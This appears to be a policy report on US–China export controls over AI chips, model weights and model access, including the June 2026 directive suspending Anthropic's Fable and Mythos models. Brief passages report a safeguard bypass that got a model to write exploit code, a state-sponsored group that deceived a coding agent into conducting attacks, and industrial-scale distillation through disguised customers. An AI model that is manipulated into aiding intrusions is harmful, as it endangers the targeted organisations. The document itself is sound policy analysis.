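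Beijing's refusals weaken the chip ban as leverage, because a sender cannot demand much in return for a good that the target's government is turning away at the border. In the concession calculation, L is the loss to whoever decides whether to concede. Alibaba and DeepSeek lose a great deal without Nvidia chips, which is why smugglers do well. The Chinese leadership evidently considers the same shortage less harmful, because each H200 that Chinese firms can't get is also an order for Huawei.

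In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had asked Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. This fits the evidence that memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's output. The United States probably has the most leverage over the memory and machines that China needs to make its own chips, but these are also what advocates of denial least want to sell.

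### The Shenzhen summit

The Busan suspensions were running out, so both governments extended them by two months before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the affiliates suspension to 10 January 2027, and Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, describes the matching Chinese steps.

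A week later, on 16 November, Washington issued the rule on rented computing power and shipments through South-east Asia. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over chip sales and preparing for a Chinese response. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), China's foreign ministry said the rule went against what the two sides had agreed. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

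Washington had kept to the literal terms of the truce, which named particular rules and left it free to write others. But a suspension is worth less to Beijing if Washington can impose a new control a week later, so Washington will probably get less in return for the next suspension.

The summit was friendly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, and that Trump planned to ask him to "do more for our farmers". The chip dispute remained unresolved. According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Trump seemed to separate the limits on the most advanced chips from continued sales of less advanced ones.

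China did not carry out its threat. On 24 November, Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that Beijing would leave its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony suspended until 27 January 2027. China may need the truce more than it admits. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that China has to stop the spiral of new controls and sees Trump as its best option. Beijing may also be saving the ban for a better moment. China's suspension ends 17 days after Washington's, so Chinese officials will know whether the affiliates rule is back before they decide. The two explanations are compatible, and both suggest that Beijing now values an end to new controls more than H200s.

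### Why bargaining undoes denial

Chips, like other durable goods, are a poor bargaining tool because the buyer can keep using them after breaking a deal. If Washington sold China a million H200s in return for three years of soybean purchases, China could stop buying soybeans after one season. Washington could not get the chips back and could only withhold future shipments. By contrast, magnet makers use up rare earths, so Beijing can restore supply in return for a concession and cut it off again if Washington goes back on its word, as Beijing showed twice in 2025. Grain was also used up, so it worked the same way.

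Renting chips to Chinese customers would suit bargaining better than selling them, because an American cloud company can end a customer's access to a data centre in Malaysia on the day a deal breaks down. Washington instead opened sales of the H200 in January 2026 and restricted rentals in November.

Washington's leverage depends on the gap between p, the chance that Beijing gets a chip if it concedes, and q, the chance that it gets the chip without conceding. American policy has kept that gap small for both the best chips and older ones. Trump has refused to offer Blackwell, so p is close to zero and Beijing has nothing to gain by conceding. For older chips, q is high. Washington allowed H20 sales after three months and H200 sales without any public concession from Beijing in return, so Chinese officials could reasonably expect to get the next chip without conceding.

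Dividing the market ought to help, and the H200 decision was an attempt to divide it by grade, allowing sales of chips two generations old while withholding newer ones. This preserves the lead in the quality of each chip, but enough old chips still provide a great deal of computing power. Beijing instead divided its mineral trade by buyer, with a standing ban on sales to American military users. Washington would find this hard to copy because it cannot check who uses a chip inside China.

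### What the chip controls have obtained

The biggest concession Washington has won with a chip ban came from a company, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker ZTE. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, which had broken sanctions on Iran and then misled officials about punishing those responsible. ZTE could not build its products without American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. In June it agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept American-appointed monitors, and in July Washington lifted the ban. The shortage was severe, the demands were modest and specific, and ZTE had good reason to believe that complying would end the ban. The shutdown also convinced Chinese leaders that China needed its own chips, which later worked against Washington.

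The controls imposed since 2022 have obtained much less from the Chinese government. Beijing released magnets in the summer of 2025 when Washington restored access to design software, and it postponed its October rare earth rules when Washington suspended the affiliates rule. Both times, Beijing gave up a measure it had adopted only that year. The 15 and 25 percent payments came out of Nvidia's and AMD's sales rather than from Beijing. The soybean and fentanyl promises were part of a bargain that was mostly about tariffs. The two governments have also agreed to talk about the risks of AI, but no public evidence connects those talks to chips.

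On the public record, Beijing has not changed any policy it held before October 2022 in order to get chips, though there may be private assurances. Washington has not publicly asked it to, and the 2022 controls did not list steps China could take to have them lifted.

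## Controls on model weights and on access to models

Chips are a poor bargaining tool because buyers keep them after a deal breaks down, and model weights are worse because buyers can also copy them. But a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only access to the model can cut off a customer at any time. The US government has tried to control both weights and access since January 2025, but neither attempt lasted long.

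### Why weights resemble no commodity

A developer that shares its model weights keeps the original and can make further copies at almost no cost, whereas a farmer who ships a tonne of wheat gives it up and must pay as much again to grow another. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open-weight models at about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second office connection can send in a little over two hours.

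Leakage therefore works differently. If smugglers get a tenth of the withheld chips into China, China still lacks the other nine-tenths. One stolen copy of a model's weights ends the whole shortage of that model, because the thief can copy it for everyone else. Suppose d developers have models of about the same standard, and each has an independent chance h of losing its weights to a thief in any year. The chance that none of them loses its weights in n years is

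(1 − h)^(d × n)

If each of four developers independently had a 10 percent chance per year of having its weights stolen, the chance that none would be stolen in two years would be about 43 percent. Nobody knows the true chance of theft, but the total risk grows with every developer that reaches the frontier.

Once a model's weights are published, a government can no longer deny them to other countries. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public file-sharing network. Barnett argues that even if a state had deleted every copy of a model, it could not prove this to its rivals.

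One thing that limits the damage from a theft of model weights is that models age quickly. A rival that was seven months behind gains about seven months, then starts to fall behind again as the developer releases stronger models. This does little to limit the damage if the rival only needs a fixed level of ability, for example to break into old, unpatched software.

Someone who steals a model's weights also needs chips to run it. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. One server with eight H200s can hold a terabyte of weights in memory and would be enough for a team of hackers. But serving millions of users takes many thousands of chips, so chip controls still limit what a rival can do with a stolen model.

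### The file, the service and the know-how

A state can restrict access to a model's weights, use of the model over the internet, or the know-how for training such a model, and each control affects different people.

| | Weights file | Use over the internet | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the foreign user gets** | The whole model | Answers, one request at a time | Methods for building new models |
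| **Can the owner cut it off later?** | No | Yes, within hours | No |
| **Main leaks** | Theft, publication | Disguised customers, distillation | Staff who change jobs, published papers |
| **American controls** | Diffusion rule of January 2025, never enforced | Directive of June 2026, lifted after 18 days | Licences for controlled technology; published research is exempt |

Know-how is the hardest of these to keep within a country. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that even a control on weights alone would shut out some of a developer's researchers, and that American companies depend on foreign talent. Barnett observes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government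 could in principle keep track of them. But they change employers, and some take files when they leave. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about its AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies.

These difficulties help explain why American policy began with chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that computing power has and trained models mostly lack. Outsiders can detect computing power from the electricity it uses, governments can keep people from getting it, and regulators can measure it.

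### The control on closed weights

The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration announced a week before it left office, contained the first American control on model weights. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), companies would need a licence to send the weights of a closed model to most countries if training it had taken 10^26 or more calculations. Ten thousand H100s running at their full rated speed would need nearly four months to do that many calculations, and real training runs are much slower.

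Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could move their own weights without a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covered some weights that companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the rule, cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful hacking operations.

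The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one, even if the closed model was above the threshold. In effect, officials gave up on denying capabilities the target could download. Under such a rule, each strong open-weight release frees some closed models from control, and by the time Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, only the very strongest closed models would still have needed a licence.

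Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal the rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March.

Two months later the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, ruled in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the refusal to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress, and that the diffusion rule was still legally in force. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected little practical effect because the office cannot compel enforcement. Another firm, Pillsbury, advised exporters to keep checking their shipments of weights against the diffusion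 rule, since the government has five years to bring a case. The uncertainty lasted until the November 2026 rule on remote access removed the category for weights.

### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of vetted partners, who used it to find and repair software flaws.

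Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) describes how this finding led to the government's order.

On 12 June at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a type of private notice the department often uses for chips. According to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, the company needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered a Canadian in Toronto, a French engineer in Chicago and Anthropic's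 own foreign staff.

The order was much broader than the stated reason for it. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, describes Lutnick's concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The order did not distinguish between those users and others, such as a hospital in Denmark.

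Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company thought the order was a misunderstanding.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including a much smaller one of its own, had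 produced the same demonstration of an attack.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it is specific enough for others to check, and it weakens the case for treating this finding as an emergency. The government may have had other evidence. Fortune relays a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though their reasons were unclear. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos to the company.

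Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that this letter did not mention Fable. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was back online the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos to its international partners, so American defenders regained access before allied ones.

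By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, a share of its computing power for testing, and staff for joint research. Some of these promises extended work already under way. Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

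The government's leverage therefore worked, but on an American company. As with the ban on ZTE in 2018, the target was losing a great deal every day, the demands were modest, and the company could expect relief if it complied. Other developers quickly learned from the case. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked it to.

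### Is using a model an export?

The directive rested on a new reading of the law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The directive also departed from the department's long-held view that use over a network is not an export, a view that had kept renting chips abroad legal. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

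Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main argument against the order. An export of technology to a foreigner inside the United States (a "deemed export") requires a "release", which means revealing the technology. Someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities from its answers, so access amounts to release. But under the rules, giving a foreigner the finished, machine-readable form of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

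Rozenshtein finds a more plausible basis in the models' answers. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build hacking tools might qualify. That would support a requirement to filter dangerous answers. To justify cutting off every foreign user, the government would have to show that the filters did not work, but whether they worked was in dispute.

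Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks whether the department followed the notice process legally required before identifying an emerging technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most pressing reason for a court to decide the question. The department can therefore still use the same kind of letter to control the next model.

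### What the locked-out customers could use instead

A user who is denied a model loses only its advantage over the best substitute. For most customers in June 2026 that advantage was small, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models were available the same evening. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. The directive worked rather like an embargo on one grain company while its competitors kept selling.

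Substitutes for American models are much worse at the hardest hacking tasks, as the July tests of Kimi K3 showed. Restricting access to only those abilities would therefore deny a rival something it could not easily replace, provided the control applied to every American developer whose models have them.

Open weights also limit what later controls can achieve. Nobody can recall K3's weights, so no future American order can leave a foreign user with a model less capable than K3 as long as that user has the chips to run it. Each more capable open release raises this minimum.

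### Distillation and disguised customers

A developer can copy some of a stronger model's abilities without having its weights, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This method, called distillation, still requires chips but saves much of the research and computing that the original developer paid for.

In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies found that since at least late 2024 the companies had taken billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American models. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

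The amount of distilled text is not enough to tell how much the companies gained. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion distilled tokens would be less than 1 percent of the total. But good answers from a stronger model are far more useful per token than ordinary web text, especially late in training, so a small quantity could still matter a lot. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not measure distillation's overall role in Chinese AI. If Chinese models fall behind as American companies block more distillation, that would be better evidence of its importance than token counts.

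Distillation is more visible to the sender's companies than chip smuggling. Every distillation request passes through the American developer's own servers, whereas Nvidia cannot see what happens to a server after a distributor sells it. The developer can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but it has difficulty telling a foreign rival from an ordinary heavy user, since the distilling companies bought access through intermediaries that hid their identities.

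Users who disguise who they are can also evade rules based on nationality. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, even though it already barred use of its products from within China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the group convinced the model that it was doing defensive testing and delegated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to it. A licence requirement would not have stopped customers who lied about who they were. Better identity checks might have, and they would also have let Anthropic avoid shutting out everyone in June 2026.

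### The cost to the developer

Anthropic lost more than two weeks of worldwide sales of its newest models. It probably recovered part of this revenue, because it mainly sells computing time and computing power was scarce, so the chips that had run the newest models could serve users of its older ones instead of standing idle, as they would have in a glut.

A permanent ban on foreign customers would hurt developers far more, because they pay for training once and have only a short time to earn the money back. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and brings in $1 billion a quarter after running costs, with 40 percent of that from abroad. It pays for itself in six months. Without foreign customers it needs ten months, and if a stronger model replaces it after nine, the developer loses money. Grain exporters could send a cancelled cargo to another buyer, but a developer could not replace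 the lost sales because it already sells to every customer it can reach.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company could not be sure that its rivals faced the same rules. Just Security notes that some observers suspected the government of singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. Whatever the government's motive, a foreign buyer choosing an American supplier now has to consider the supplier's standing with the administration as well as the quality of its model.

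### Allied governments and national AI

The directive did the most harm to people it did not target. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Semafor found that European and other allied officials were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

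Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, conclude that access to the best models is becoming part of national defence against hacking, and that the state where the models are made can withdraw it within days. They doubt that more than a handful of states can avoid this dependence by building their own models, an approach often called "sovereign AI". The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so keeping up for three years means multiplying the budget by between 8 and 43. Two countries also control about 90 percent of the computing power that developers use for such models.

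They think other kinds of independence are achievable. A government can run models on domestic computers, under its own laws and with its own data. It can negotiate guarantees of access with the United States, pool resources with its neighbours, and keep a good open-weight model ready in case the guarantees fail. Running an open-weight model domestically is the strongest protection against a cutoff, because neither Washington nor the developer can disable a downloaded file on a computer the government owns. The chips would mostly be American, but those already installed would keep working.

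Allies could adopt open-weight models as insurance against Washington, but the strongest ones are Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski find the open-weight option both more capable and more politically exposed than most people assume. An ally that adopted Kimi K3 would rely for new versions on companies that American agencies accuse of copying American models, and Beijing could stop those companies from publishing.

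The American soybean ban of 1973 is the closest commodity parallel to the June directive. Both covered every foreign customer and hurt allies who had no part in the problem each was meant to solve. The soybean ban lasted only about three months and the model restrictions 18 days, but each gave a friendly government a reason to plan for the next interruption.

Replacing American AI models differs from replacing American soybeans in speed and in who benefits. Brazil needed more than a decade to turn savannah into soybean fields, whereas a ministry with suitable chips can have a weaker substitute model running within days. Japan's money went to Brazil, which had no quarrel with the United States, but customers who leave American models for open-weight ones mostly switch to models from China, the country the controls are meant to hold back.

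The parallel also suggests that the immediate damage will be modest. Japan still buys most of its soybeans from the United States, and most foreign customers will probably go on using the best American models while keeping an alternative in reserve. A second or third interruption would probably do more harm than the first.

### Strong over customers, weak over rivals

Online access to AI models meets most of the conditions for leverage better than grain or chips do. The sender can cut it off in hours and restore it just as fast, so a promise to restore it is easy to believe. Users cannot stockpile it, and no model from outside the United States is an equal substitute for the hardest tasks.

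These conditions hold only for customers, many of which are allied governments and companies. Washington asked nothing of them in June. If it made demands, for example over export controls on chipmaking machines, it could do them real damage, but each use would strengthen their case for leaving. Anthropic does not sell in China, so it has no customers there to cut off, and Chinese developers' own models trail by three to nine months. Beijing would have little reason to make concessions to end that delay.

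Even so, a delay of a few months can improve security. Software flaws are dangerous until someone repairs them, and a model that finds flaws helps whoever gets it first. Suppose defenders with early access repair 30 percent of the remaining serious flaws each month. About 24 percent would remain after four months and 8 percent after seven. A control that only delayed a rival by seven months would therefore give defenders time to remove most of the danger from that set of flaws.

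AI models are quickly getting better at cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 that the best model could complete nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best model eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. But no public model had completed the whole attack by then, and the attacks were fairly easy to detect. Real attacks have mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

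Giving defenders a head start is a poor argument for the order of June 2026, because the order took the models away from defenders too. Banks in Frankfurt and Seoul run much the same software as banks in New York, and a flaw left unrepaired abroad is still useful to an attacker. Giving the stronger version only to vetted defenders, including foreign ones, is a better way to provide that head start. The government had reason to be careful about the vetting, since Semafor reports American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

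The security argument for controls is strongest for the weights themselves. A government that wrongly allows online access to a model can withdraw it the same day, but no later order can undo the export or theft of its weights. This favours strict protection of the weights and lighter, more selective controls on use. The diffusion rule set security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad, but the Commerce Department never enforced them, and no general American rule on weights has replaced it.

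By September 2026 access followed a similar pattern, though no law required it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 was on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners working in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for such decisions. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Mayer Brown suggests that the department publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that developers and their foreign customers know in advance which models it might restrict. This is a smaller step and needs no new law.
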